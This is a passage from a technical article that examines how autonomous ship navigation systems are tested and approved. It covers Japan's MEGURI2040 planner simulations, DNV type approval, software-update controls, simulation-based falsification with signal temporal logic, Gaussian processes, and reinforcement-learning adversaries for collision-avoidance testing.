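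More is public about the simulation tests in the ministry's inspection. Kokubun (2026) explains in *Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)* how the Japan Ship Technology Research Association organised them for the four ships. A fast simulator runs the planner through a series of scenarios and calculates 13 measures of the planner's behaviour, including the smallest distance to the other ship, the distance when passing ahead of its bow, and CPA and TCPA over time. The scenarios are divided into four sets.

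| Set | What the planner faces |
|---|---|
| Basic | 84 encounters in open water: 13 with one other ship, 4 with one other ship and a change of course, 67 with two other ships |
| Practical | Complications such as a ship that moves unexpectedly, a moment when no avoiding route exists, shallows, shipping lanes or fishing boats |
| Real-sea | Traffic in the ship's intended waters, built from past AIS and radar records |
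| Accident | Conditions from past maritime accidents |

A panel of experts then decides whether the planner passes. Members need experience of handling similar ships in the relevant waters and a second qualification, such as being a pilot or a maritime instructor. They cannot all come from one company. If they are unsure after watching an animation of the encounter, they view the encounter again from the bridge of a ship-handling simulator.

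A planner fails if it breaks the traffic rules or makes an unacceptably dangerous manoeuvre. Kokubun's examples include trying to pass between two oncoming ships, turning back to the original course into the path of a second ship, and crossing directly behind a fishing vessel that may be trawling. Judging the last case requires knowing what the fishing vessel is doing, which may depend on the lights and shapes that people still watch for on the ferry.

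Kokubun gives no numerical thresholds for any of the 13 measures, which leaves the assessment to expert judgement. That is reasonable where the collision rules themselves depend on good seamanship, and a captain can see that a technically lawful turn would alarm the other crew. But it makes results hard to compare, and the planner developers themselves asked to avoid cases in which experts disagree about the same calculation. The association plans to collect enough expert verdicts to automate the assessment, starting with encounters between two ships. Publishing the resulting thresholds would answer much of the criticism that goal-based rules make approvals hard to compare.

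The panel assessed eight planners across the four ships, and all eight passed. Two were for Genbu, from developers Kokubun identifies only as F and G. An outsider therefore cannot match ARS to a particular result, or tell how many revisions any planner needed before it passed.

The simulator also assumes that sensor data are complete and accurate, so a pass is evidence only about decisions made with perfect information. It does not show how the system would act if the sensors missed a fishing boat or own ship's position was wrong. Passing the 84 scenarios also does not establish a failure rate, because they are a fixed list that developers can practise on. If they were random encounters, passing all of them would put the failure rate below about 3.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, by the rule of thumb given earlier.

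Kokubun reports that the chair, Imazu, wanted a version of every basic scenario in which the other ship behaves unexpectedly and leaves own ship few ways to avoid a collision. The ministry and ClassNK asked how the experts would judge such situations. A developer could write these variants by hand or use a program to search for them, as the next section describes.

### Which parts are learned

Genbu's camera system is the part that most clearly uses machine learning. Orca AI supplies the system, which has three units with colour and thermal cameras that together cover 360 degrees around the ship. Software detects objects in the images and sends tracks to the navigation system. ClassNK also qualified this function, according to *Orca AI Receives ClassNK Qualification for Autonomous Ship Perception*, a company press release that The Maritime Executive published on 6 April 2026.

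Orca AI's chief technology officer says the work with ClassNK covered accuracy, sensor fusion and benchmarking. The release includes no detection rate, range or false-alarm rate, and no details of the weather conditions or vessel types in the tests. The qualification is evidence that an outside body examined the product, but an outsider can't tell what it demonstrated. The system could have met a demanding criterion on large ships by day and still be weak on small boats at night.

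It is less clear whether ARS contains any learned components. Kobe University's *人工知能をコア技術とする内航船の操船支援システム開発* (2021) reports a joint project in which the university, Japan Marine Science and MTI, NYK's technology arm, trained a collision-avoidance program with deep Q-learning. In this form of reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates the future reward of each possible command. ClassNK's announcement on ARS does not mention that project, and a shared developer is not enough to conclude that the two programs are related.

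| Part of the system | Learned? | What is public about its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Camera recognition (Orca AI) | Yes | A ClassNK qualification, known from a press release; no accuracy figures |
| Radar target analysis | Not disclosed | A short description by NYK; no results |
| Avoidance planner (ARS) | Not disclosed | The test method and pass verdicts; no scores or thresholds |
| Route execution (steering and speed) | Not disclosed | The types of manoeuvre in the simulations; no results |

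The division of work between people and machines also determines what inspectors test. In the minutes of a ministry working group, MLIT's *第4回安全基準・検査WG（議事概要）* (2025), a member asked whether inspectors would check the ability to detect drifting objects. The secretariat replied that they would if the applicant assigned that task to the system, but not if people were to do it. Two ships with the same certificate could therefore have systems that recognise different objects, so each crew has to know exactly which objects it is still responsible for spotting.

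### What service has shown so far

All four MEGURI2040 ships had entered commercial service by August 2026, according to an update from The Nippon Foundation (2026). The update is evidence that owners are using the systems, but it does not measure their safety because it leaves out how many hours the ships sailed under automation, how often crews took over, and how close the ships came to other vessels.

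The roll-on/roll-off ship Hokuren Maru No. 2 may eventually provide the most informative record. Its round trip of about 1,600 kilometres between Hitachi and Kushiro crosses waters that have many fishing boats and can be foggy (The Nippon Foundation, *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships*, 2026). In early 2026, the foundation also tested supporting several ships at once from shore (The Nippon Foundation, March 2026).

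The data needed for a better account should exist, because Japan's standard requires each system to record when and why it signals the crew to take over, and when they do. The system must also log faults, alarms, and the wind and other conditions used to decide whether the ship has left its operational design domain. The owner must keep these records for six months, compared with at least 30 days under the MASS Code.

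Owners must also report four kinds of defect to the ministry even when no accident follows:

- the system behaves differently from its approved specification;
- it fails to do its job inside its design domain and does not ask the crew to take over;
- it does not recognise that it has left the domain and tries to continue;
- it does not hand over promptly after leaving the domain or after the crew chooses to override it.

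The second and third items describe silent failures, which are the hardest for a supervisor to catch. The ministry can investigate a report and publishes the facts where it considers this necessary. Publishing the totals regularly, including zeros, would let outsiders distinguish a low number of incidents from a lack of reporting.

Automation is meant to let ships sail with fewer people, who must still handle other emergencies, such as fires. *Engine Room Fire Drill Under Reduced Onboard Crewing* (Sakurai, 2026) reports a timed drill on Genbu in October 2025, in which a team of six practised responding to an engine-room fire. Genbu normally sails with eight or nine people. The target was to release carbon dioxide into the engine room within 10 minutes, and the team took about seven and a half minutes in each of two attempts.

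In a third drill, the first engineer was "injured" and out of contact. Releasing the carbon dioxide took 11 minutes 32 seconds, and the log contains neither a roll call nor an order to release the gas. Carbon dioxide puts out a fire by displacing oxygen, so releasing it without knowing where everyone is could kill a crew member. The drill took place in port under set conditions and did not test collision avoidance, but it shows that a smaller crew can make a ship less safe even when the navigation system works perfectly.

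### What collision-free hours can prove

The rule of thumb for encounters also works for hours. If a ship has collisions independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ per hour, its chance of having none in *n* hours is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}.$$

Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound on λ of about 3/*n*.

| Hours without a collision | 95% upper bound per hour | Same bound in collisions per ship-year |
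|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 in 10,000 | about 5 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | about 1 every 4 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 every 114 years |

Between 30 January and 7 October 2026, Genbu could have collected at most 6,000 hours, including time in port. Even if its system had been active throughout and had no collisions, that record would only rule out a rate above about four collisions a year. Shipowners would not accept even half that rate. Showing that the rate is below one collision per million hours would take three million hours without a collision, which is about 340 years for one ship or 85 years for the four MEGURI2040 ships together.

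The MASS Code and the Japanese programme both use a conventional ship as the benchmark, so a comparison needs a collision rate for conventional ships of similar size on similar routes. The Nippon Foundation instead cites the claim that human error causes about 80 per cent of marine accidents. That figure, like the similar estimates quoted earlier, is not a collision rate.

If conventional ships on Genbu's route had one collision per 100 ship-years (an assumed rate), an automated ship would need 300 collision-free ship-years to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse. An automated ship exactly as safe as a conventional one would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing those 300 years without a collision, so a regulator who required this proof would reject most systems that were merely as good as a human crew. A ship ten times safer would have a 74 per cent chance of passing.

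Genbu's operating hours would also measure the system and the crew together. If an alert officer corrects every serious mistake, the collision count stays at zero however often the system errs, so that record cannot justify taking the officer off the bridge.

Interventions are more useful here because they happen more often. Suppose crews took over 20 times in 5,000 hours because they feared a collision, a rate of 4 per 1,000 hours with a 95 per cent range of about 2.4 to 6.2. A few months of data would be enough to detect a large change. Engineers could then replay each case in a simulator without the takeover and estimate whether the system would have resolved it. If one of the 20 would have ended in a collision, the estimated collision rate for the unattended system is 2 per 10,000 hours, or nearly two a year.

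These counts can also mislead, because a cautious officer takes over early and makes the system look worse, while an inattentive one makes it look better. The owner should therefore record close passes whether or not anybody intervened. The distance measures from the Japanese planner tests would suit this, because the owner could calculate them from the ship's logs after every voyage and compare them with the simulated results.

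### HiNAS Control and type approval

A maker can collect hours faster by selling one product to many ships. *Japan and South Korea Advance Autonomous Navigation* (The Maritime Executive, April 2026) reports that the Norwegian classification society DNV has given type approval to HiNAS Control, a navigation support system from Avikus, part of the South Korean group HD Hyundai. Avikus and DNV spent three years defining safety requirements and a way to verify them. Avikus says this is the first such recognition for a mass-produced autonomous navigation system for several types of vessel, and that ships can now install HiNAS Control "without additional verification".

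Type approval normally starts with a design review. The maker then tests a sample of the product, and the society checks that production units will match it. For marine electronics, the tests usually include vibration, heat, humidity and electromagnetic interference. A navigation system also needs tests of its functions. The report on HiNAS Control does not include DNV's criteria for those functions or the test results, so the public evidence is no stronger than it is for ARS.

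Avikus's claim can only be true of the product's common features. A camera with a clear view on one ship may have a crane in front of it on another. The planner also needs data on how quickly each ship turns and stops, and the system has to exchange data correctly with that ship's radar and autopilot. The same issue applies to Genbu's technology. NYK ordered a 200-metre car carrier with the navigation system from MEGURI2040 and planned to test it on commercial voyages, instead of relying on the results from a shorter container ship.

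HiNAS Control is undergoing a second assessment. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai Samho, Avikus and ClassNK Sign Autonomous Navigation System MOU* (2026), a ClassNK release, describes a joint study of a liquefied gas carrier with the system aboard. ClassNK will review whether the ship's design meets the requirements for one of its autonomous navigation notations, which DNV's approval of the product did not establish. Avikus's chief executive welcomed the project as a chance to verify the technology's safety objectively.

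DNV's recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671, is meant to help assess what vibration tests and cable checks cannot, such as whether a neural network was trained on enough examples of small boats. It is voluntary guidance that builds assurance from explicit claims about a system, each supported by evidence, throughout the system's life. For a camera lookout, a useful claim would specify the acceptable miss rate for a particular object, distance and set of conditions, such as a 10-metre fishing boat at 2 nautical miles in daylight and clear air. The evidence would be a test on enough independent examples of that exact case. A claim that the camera is "suitable for autonomous navigation" is too vague to disprove.

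DNV also has class rules, known as AROS, for autonomous and remotely operated ships. They distinguish between functions, such as navigation and engineering, and between degrees of automation, from decision support to full autonomy. *ST Engineering’s AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle* (Ozberk, 2026) reports an early use of these rules. AUTONOMAST, made by the Singaporean company ST Engineering, is a kit that converts crewed vessels into uncrewed ones. DNV assessed navigation, cooperation between people and machines, remote supervision, fallback behaviour and fault management.

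The result was an approval in principle, which confirms that a design is feasible and has no major technical obstacle. Ozberk cautions that it does not permit every vessel with the equipment to operate. Japan's programme reached that stage in March 2022, when ClassNK and the French society Bureau Veritas approved the concept of an earlier autonomous framework (NYK, *Fully Autonomous Ship Framework Obtains AiP from Classification Societies*, 2022). Genbu entered service almost four years later.

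### After a software update

All these approvals apply to a system as it was when tested, but a ship may stay in service for 20 or 30 years. In *Preparing for autonomy*, an undated interview on the website of the equipment maker ABB, ClassNK expected updates to follow existing practice, in which the supplier contacts the user and "the user will follow the supplier's instructions". That works for a corrected display but is less convincing for a new version of a neural network that processes camera images, because the supplier would be judging its own change.

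ClassNK's review now also requires the company that integrates the system aboard to submit documents on software versions, according to Yamada. The Japanese version of Yamada's presentation, *MEGURI2040においてNKが実施した審査・検査の概要*, also lists a change-management procedure among the documents that suppliers submit for approval. The value of that procedure depends on which changes must go back to ClassNK.

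The ministry's standard requires a new risk assessment when the concept of operations, operational envelope or design domain changes. The shipping company must have its own process for approving safety-relevant software changes and must inform the departments concerned. The owner also needs official approval to alter the document that sets the conditions for safe use. Retraining a neural network that processes camera images might change none of those conditions, so these provisions could leave the decision to the company and its supplier.

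Under type approval, makers normally have to report changes to an approved design, and the classification society decides which tests to repeat. If it accepts a faulty update, the fault can reach every ship with the product.

A retrained network can have a better average score and still miss vessels that the old version detected, so the average is not enough to decide whether it is safe to install. For example, in a test set of 10,000 vessels, the old version might miss 200 and the new version 150. Of those 150, 60 might be vessels that the old version detected, and most of the 60 might be small fishing boats. Engineers can find this out by running both versions on the same stored images and examining every vessel that only the old one detected. To do this, they need to have kept the images, including some that the developer did not use for retraining.

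Repeating the 84 basic scenarios would not reveal the problem, because the simulator used for them gives the planner perfect information about every ship. The result would be the same with the old network, the new one, or no camera at all. Hours at sea with the old version count as evidence for the new one only to the extent that tests show the two behave alike.

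## Searching a simulator for encounters that defeat the system

Japan's planner tests use a fixed list of basic scenarios. A program can instead search for new encounters that the system handles badly. The tester states a requirement, such as a minimum distance between ships. The program runs simulated encounters, changing them each time, until the ship breaks the requirement. Engineers call this method falsification. It needs no access to the collision-avoidance code, because the program only has to set up the traffic and record what the ship does.

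### Connecting closed code to a virtual ship

Makers often keep their code secret, and a neural network is hard to interpret even when the code is open. Testers call such a system a black box. They can still run it through co-simulation, in which each maker compiles its part of the ship into a sealed module with defined inputs and outputs. A coordinating program runs the modules together and passes values between them at set times. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) built a virtual ship this way from modules for the hull, engine, rudder, autopilot, speed control and collision avoidance. They test a different collision-avoidance system by swapping that module.

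The manufacturer still has to cooperate. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems*, which presents a prototype test system, lists cooperation with manufacturers as one of its key topics. The tester also needs proof that the sealed module contains the same software version as the ship, because results from another version would apply to a different product.

### More encounters than anyone can run

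If a tester describes another ship by its bearing, distance, course and speed, and allows ten values for each, there are 10,000 possible encounters with one ship, 100 million with two and a trillion with three. At one second per simulation, the two-ship set would take about three years and the three-ship set about 32,000 years. These counts assume that the other ships hold their course and speed, and letting them turn makes the number far larger.

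Experts can pick the encounters by hand, but they tend to choose dangers they already know. Recorded traffic is more realistic. In *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios*, Sun, Zhao and Fu (2026) started from a year of AIS tracks in the Singapore Strait. They note that nearly all such records show routine navigation and that near misses are rare, so replaying them covers few dangerous encounters.

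Random sampling has a similar weakness. If failures occupy one part in 100,000 of the scenario space, 10,000 random encounters have less than a 10 per cent chance of including one. *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* uses Sobol sequences, which spread the samples more evenly than random draws do, and then uses predefined rules to pick out hazardous encounters. This saves simulation time, but it applies the rules before the system under test has reacted to the traffic, so they can discard an encounter that looks harmless but would defeat that particular system.

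A falsification program uses the result of each run to choose the next. It needs a number that measures how close each run came to failing, because a pass/fail result doesn't distinguish one pass from another.

### Turning a rule into a score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. It joins inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", and adds two operators. **G** ("always") means a condition holds throughout a period, and **F** ("eventually") means it holds at some moment in the period.

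Rule 16 tells the give-way vessel to take early and substantial action and keep well clear. With *d* for the distance between the ships in nautical miles and Δψ for own ship's change of course to starboard, one possible translation is

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}\,(d \ge 0.5)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,5]}\,(\Delta\psi \ge 30^\circ).$$

In words, the ships always stay at least 0.5 miles apart, and own ship turns at least 30 degrees within the first five minutes. All three figures are invented for this example.

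The robustness value measures the margin by which a voyage satisfies the formula. For the distance condition it is the margin at the worst moment:

$$\rho = \min_t\,\bigl(d(t) - 0.5\bigr).$$

The value is +0.2 if the smallest distance is 0.7 miles and −0.2 if it is 0.3 miles. "Eventually" takes the value at the best moment in the period instead of the worst. "And" takes the smaller of two values, so one broken condition makes the whole formula's value negative.

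Dividing each margin by its required value and capping the result at +1 and −1 puts miles and degrees on a common scale so they can be compared. The table applies this formula to the crossing from the first section, in which own ship turns 45 degrees either at once or after eight minutes.

| Turn | Smallest distance | Distance score | Early-turn score | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.2 miles | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
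| After eight minutes | 1.1 miles | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The late turn fails although the ships pass more than a mile apart. A negative value therefore means a broken requirement, and the ships may have been far from colliding. Someone has to judge how serious each failure is.

In *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, DNV engineers Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025) wrote formulas for COLREGs Rules 2, 6, 8 and 13 to 17, and scaled every score to between −1 and +1. They did not include Rule 19, on restricted visibility, so these formulas cannot show whether a system switches to the right rules in fog.

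### Predicting the scenarios between tests

In *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues (2022) tested a collision-avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel, using robustness values to decide which simulation to run next. After each simulation, they updated a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the robustness value of every untested scenario and the uncertainty of each estimate.

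The model assumes that similar scenarios give similar results. A common way to express this is to let the correlation between the scores of two scenarios *x* and *x′* fall with the distance between them:

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here *s* is how much scores vary overall, and the length scale ℓ is how far apart two scenarios can be before one reveals little about the other. Let *m* be the score the tester expects before any test, **ρ** the scores so far, **K** the table of *k* values between the tested scenarios, and **k** the list of *k* values between *x* and each of them. The estimate for *x* and its variance are then

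$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\rho} - m), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = s^2 - \mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

Suppose only the target's speed varies, *m* and *s* are both 0.2, and ℓ is 2 knots. Tests at 10 and 14 knots gave +0.3 and +0.1. For 12 knots, the model estimates +0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Two standard deviations below the estimate is −0.04, so a violation is still plausible, and the tester should run that case.

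Torben and colleagues' program tests scenarios with a low estimated score or high uncertainty. It can combine the two criteria by choosing the scenario with the smallest lower bound, μ − 2σ. The search ends when a simulation breaks the requirement, or when the model covers the whole range of scenarios to the tester's chosen confidence, for example with every lower bound above zero. Torben and colleagues report that the method produced a pass-or-fail result in feasible time and found violations that would have been hard to find by manual or brute-force testing.

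The confidence depends heavily on ℓ. If the tester in the example assumes 4 knots instead of 2, the same two tests give a standard deviation of 0.035 at 12 knots. The lower bound rises to +0.13, and the program treats 12 knots as safe without simulating it. Software can estimate ℓ from the results, but a few early tests in an easy part of the range can make the system look smoother than it is.

A planner's choice can change abruptly when the encounter changes slightly. If it passes ahead of a target doing 12.0 knots but behind one doing 12.1, the smallest distance between the ships can jump, and a smooth model will blur that jump. Having 95 per cent confidence about each scenario also does not give 95 per cent confidence that none of them fails. The model covers only the parameters the tester varied, so if every simulated target held its course, the result is no evidence about targets that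 turn.

### An adversary that steers the other ships

Fitting such a model gets harder as the number of parameters grows, and ships that turn repeatedly add many. Sitorus and colleagues at the Norwegian university NTNU, the research institute SINTEF and DNV used a reinforcement-learning agent, the adversary, to give two other ships up to five new waypoints each during a simulation. Each waypoint is defined by a direction and a leg length, so the adversary chooses up to 20 numbers in addition to the starting positions.

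The method is a form of adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues developed for aircraft collision avoidance. The adversary receives a higher reward the closer it brings the simulation to a failure, and over many simulations it learns which moves lead to one.

In this study, only the tester uses machine learning, and the system under test is a short hand-written program. If a ship is on course to pass too close within a set time, the program commands half throttle and a fixed turn to starboard. If several ships meet this condition, it ranks them by TCPA, CPA and closing speed and responds only to the highest-ranked ship until its next assessment. The engineers describe this inability to weigh several threats at once as a known limitation.

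The adversary takes control after 250 seconds. It may change a ship's direction by at most 30 degrees at each waypoint, and every new waypoint must bring the ship closer to its destination. During the simulation, the adversary gains reward for heading towards an interception and loses reward for abrupt changes of direction. If the simulation ends without the target failure, the adversary receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the ships missed each other.

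The adversary cannot observe all of the ship's internal state because some modules are sealed, so its main version uses recurrent proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps a memory of earlier observations. The engineers compared it with ordinary PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), two learning algorithms without this memory. They trained each version five times on 100 starting cases from DNV's traffic generator and counted how many cases it turned into collisions.

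| Adversary | Mean collisions per 100 cases | Range over five runs | Mean training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 66.8 | 64–69 | 5.4 days |
| PPO | 65.2 | 58–71 | 6.0 days |
| SAC | 51.8 | 43–57 | 7.1 days |

The gap of 1.6 collisions between the two PPO versions is too small to show that the version with memory finds more failures, though its results varied less between runs. The study's more detailed comparison, 68 collisions against 58, uses the worst of the five PPO runs.

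Nobody reports how many of the 100 cases end in a collision when the other ships sail straight on or turn at random, so the table does not show how many collisions the adversary adds. The counts also come from the cases the adversary trained on, so they are weak evidence that it would do as well on new ones. Without results from a second system that can weigh several threats, it is unclear how many collisions came from the known weakness and how many would have happened to any ship with two others chasing it.

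Sitorus and colleagues then changed the system so that it turned to port instead of starboard. The trained adversary caused collisions in only 19 cases, down from 68. They trained it for another 10 million steps, using each version of the system in about half the simulations, and it then caused collisions in 55 cases against each version.

Retraining the adversary showed that collisions had dropped by almost three-quarters after the software update mostly because the old adversary had learned tactics that worked against the old version. A tester who only reran the old adversary might have concluded that the update had made the ship safer. The new version also complies less well with the COLREGs, because Rule 14 requires a turn to starboard in a head-on encounter. A fair comparison needs an adversary trained against each version, which at the speeds in the table means several days of computing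 per update.

### Finding a failure, the likeliest failure and the failure rate

It is easy to read "67 collisions in 100 cases" as a failure rate of 67 per cent. Sitorus and colleagues distinguish three aims of black-box testing, and only one of them produces a rate. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* in real traffic, the aims are:

- falsification: find any *x* with ρ(*x*) < 0;
- most-likely failure analysis: among all such *x*, find the one with the largest *p*(*x*);
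- failure probability estimation: add up *p*(*x*) over every *x* that fails.

Falsification requires no knowledge of real traffic, and one verified failure is enough to show a developer that the system needs more work. Torben and colleagues search for such failures and also try to establish when none remain.

Finding the most likely failure requires a model of what other ships usually do. In standard adaptive stress testing, the adversary receives a reward of log *p* for each move, where *p* is the move's probability under that model. The reward is close to zero for ordinary moves and strongly negative for strange ones. Adding the logs of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence of moves that leads to a collision with the highest total reward is also the most probable.

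The Norwegian study changes this reward. In place of log *p*, it uses a bell curve that peaks when successive steering choices are the same, and the curve's shape is not based on recorded traffic. The adversary also earns reward for aiming at own ship. The search therefore finds collisions with fairly smooth tracks. Nothing shows that these are the most likely collisions at sea, although the study describes its method as guiding the search towards likely failures.

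Estimating a failure probability requires the most information. A tester can estimate it from an adversary's results by weighting them. Suppose the adversary produces a certain kind of dangerous turn 1,000 times as often as real ships do. Each collision that follows should then count as a thousandth of a collision, so 67 per cent becomes about 7 in 10,000. The tester has to know how often real ships make that turn, and the adversary must have some chance of producing every kind of failure that can occur. AIS records can show how often ships make common manoeuvres, but they contain few examples of the rare ones that cause collisions.

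### Is the simulator close enough to the ship?

A falsification program will find collisions caused by errors in the simulator as readily as those caused by errors in the planner. If the virtual ship turns too slowly, the search may return collisions that the real ship would have avoided, and if it turns too quickly, the search misses real failures. The modules in the Norwegian study also include no sensors, so the collisions it found come from bad decisions based on accurate traffic data, as in the Japanese planner tests.

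False alarms are easier to handle because engineers can check each failure separately. They can rerun it in a more detailed simulator or with a scale model, or repeat a safe version at sea with a larger required distance. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes a facility where researchers can run the same software in simulation and on a model vessel in a basin. One group has used the model to test automated docking.

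Engineers cannot rerun a failure that was missed, but they can require a margin. If comparisons with sea trials show that simulated passing distances are wrong by up to 0.1 miles, a robustness value of +0.2 is still a pass and one of +0.05 is inconclusive. The same paper reports that Krasowski and colleagues (2025) calculated bounds on robustness values that allow for errors in the model of the ship. This works only as far as someone has measured the errors. For example, reproducing a ship's turning circle in calm water does not show that a simulator is accurate in a following sea.

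DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* argues that real-life testing alone will not provide enough assurance for complex automated systems. DNV has an interest in that conclusion because it is developing a large-scale automatic testing tool, but the figures for collision-free hours in the previous section support it.

### Would a real ship behave like that?

Makers can reasonably object if their system is marked down for being hit by simulated ships that were pursuing it. In the Norwegian study, one adversary controls two ships, neither tries to avoid a collision, and the reward encourages interception. Some of the resulting collisions may have been unavoidable for any vessel.

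Sitorus and colleagues designed the waypoints partly to address this. In earlier maritime work, the adversary set a ship's accelerations at short, regular intervals, which could produce jerky tracks and ships that kept steering at their victim. Limiting the adversary to a few forward waypoints makes the tracks smoother. But a ship on a smooth track can still break every rule, and the researchers did not ask navigators whether they found the encounters credible.

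Sun and colleagues trained a neural network on the Singapore tracks to generate new variations of them, then paired these variations and shifted them in time until two ships came dangerously close. Each ship on its own should therefore move like real traffic. But the network generates each track without the other ship present, so the ships don't try to avoid each other the way real crews normally would if they saw a collision developing.

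Strange behaviour by other ships is still a legitimate test, since Rule 17 exists because some vessels fail to give way. A tester could sort the failures by what the other ship did. A collision with a ship that merely held its course when it should have turned indicates a serious defect. If the other ship altered course towards own ship four times, the tester should first calculate whether any manoeuvre could have prevented the collision. If none could, the encounter is evidence about the limits of the operational envelope, not about the planner.

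### Whose version of the rules?

The COLREGs leave some thresholds open, so the score also depends on the values someone chose for them. If the ships come no closer than 0.3 miles, the system fails a 0.5-mile requirement but passes a 0.25-mile one.

Some disagreements concern the logic, so adjusting a threshold cannot settle them. Krasowski and Althoff (2024) gave the stand-on rule the lowest priority in their encoding, because the give-way rules take over if the other vessel's change of course makes own ship the give-way vessel. Pedersen and colleagues reply that this may breach Rule 13(d), under which an overtaking vessel must keep clear until it is finally past, however the bearing changes. If a faster ship comes up from behind on own ship's starboard side, it begins to look like a vessel crossing from starboard as it draws level. A program that then reclassifies the encounter would make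 own ship give way to a ship that must itself keep clear, and the two might turn into each other.

Pedersen and colleagues' own formula for the stand-on vessel is also questionable. They suggest that the vessel should hold its course until the other ship is about 7 minutes from a collision, must act at 5 minutes, and should never let the other ship come within 2 minutes of a collision. The formula uses only the 7-minute and 2-minute limits, so a stand-on vessel that waited until 3 minutes before impact could score well if its manoeuvre then kept the other ship outside the 2-minute limit.

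Another difficulty appears in their test encounter, where one ship approaches own ship head-on while a second crosses from port. Own ship should turn to starboard for the first and hold its course for the second. If the second ship is still outside the 7-minute limit, turning properly for the first violates the formula for the second. A program that searches for low scores will tend to find encounters like this, where even an excellent captain would score badly on one rule.

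Testers can reduce these problems by publishing their formulas and storing the simulated tracks, so that others can score the same voyages with different thresholds. Failures that remain under every reasonable encoding deserve attention first. But rescoring is limited because the original formula also determined which encounters the program explored. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* uses such searches to train a steering policy, so a mistake in the formula can affect the ship's behaviour as well as its test results.

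### When the search finds nothing

Sitorus and colleagues write that testers deem a system safe if a finite search finds no failure, or if its estimated failure probability is low enough. Their own results show that the first criterion is too lenient. In one starting case, own ship was much faster than the other two ships, and both PPO adversaries failed to cause a collision. SAC, the weakest of the three adversaries overall, caused one by sending a ship out at a wide angle, then turning it sharply. A tester who had used only the best adversary would have recorded that case as a pass.

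In two other cases all three adversaries failed, and the engineers could explain why. The other ships were too slow, too far away or on tracks from which they could not reach own ship. This explanation is better evidence than a failed search alone, because anyone can check the geometry.

The 3/*n* rule of thumb does not apply here either, because a search chooses each encounter based on the result of the previous one instead of sampling at random. A million unsuccessful attempts by a poor adversary may all have been similar encounters.

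*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud et al., 2024) uses simulation for a narrower purpose. It divides the safety argument for a ferry into contracts, in which a component guarantees a result as long as stated assumptions hold. For example, a planner might guarantee a distance of 0.5 miles if it receives accurate tracks of no more than three ships. A search can then look for encounters that meet those assumptions but break the guarantee, while other evidence has to show that the sensors deliver such tracks. If the search finds no failure, that result applies to a specific claim and a defined range of encounters.

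A tester can also check the search itself by planting a defect in a copy of the software, for instance by making it ignore every third ship. If the search misses the planted defect in the time allowed, a clean result on the original software is weak evidence.

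## A learned steering policy outside its training encounters

When a search finds an encounter in which a learned steering policy fails, engineers can add it to the simulator and train the policy on it. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues compared policies trained this way with policies trained only on random encounters, and tested both groups on random encounters and on encounters found by search. All of their results come from simulations with one other ship on the open sea.

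### Inputs, commands and rewards

Every 15 seconds the policy receives eleven numbers. Two are own ship's speed and rate of turn, six describe the other ship's distance, direction, speed and relative heading, and three describe the distance and direction of the goal. The numbers are exact, with no sensor error. A neural network with a memory of earlier steps turns them into two commands, one for speed and one for rate of turn.

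The reward has seven terms. At every step, the policy receives a small reward for progress towards the goal and small penalties for hard use of the controls, for pointing away from the goal when no encounter is under way, and for a speed outside 7.5 to 10 metres per second (about 15 to 19 knots). It also receives a bonus for arriving and a penalty for breaking a traffic rule. Coming within 1.8 kilometres of the other ship brings a penalty and ends the run.

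The designers wrote the traffic rules as temporal-logic formulas. These cover crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters in which own ship must give way. The duty to give way begins once the ships have spent a full minute on course to pass too close within the next seven minutes. Own ship then has 75 seconds to turn by at least 20 degrees and 150 seconds to remove the risk.

The ordinary policies trained on encounters with a ship that moved at random. For the other policies, a search program ran throughout training. From each starting position, it tried up to 320 tracks for the other ship, looking for one that made the policy break a rule, and added the result to a pool of 1,024 practice encounters. The other ship had to follow the rules, so that any violation was own ship's fault.

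Müller and colleagues used three search algorithms, which gave them four kinds of policy. They trained each kind ten times, each time with a different random seed, the number that sets the network's initial values and its practice encounters. They tested every policy on 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 adversarial ones from the practice pools.

### Runs in which no rule applied

| Measure | Random encounters, ordinary policies | Random encounters, search-trained policies | Adversarial encounters, ordinary policies | Adversarial encounters, search-trained policies |
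|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Compliance in all runs | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |
| Compliance where a rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

The ordinary policies' score of 95.7 per cent looks respectable until one notices that no rule applied in 79 per cent of those runs. The formula counts such a run as compliant, because a ship that meets nobody cannot fail to give way. If a rule applies in a fraction *e* of runs and the policy complies in a fraction *c* of those, the headline score is

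$$C = (1 - e) + e\,c.$$

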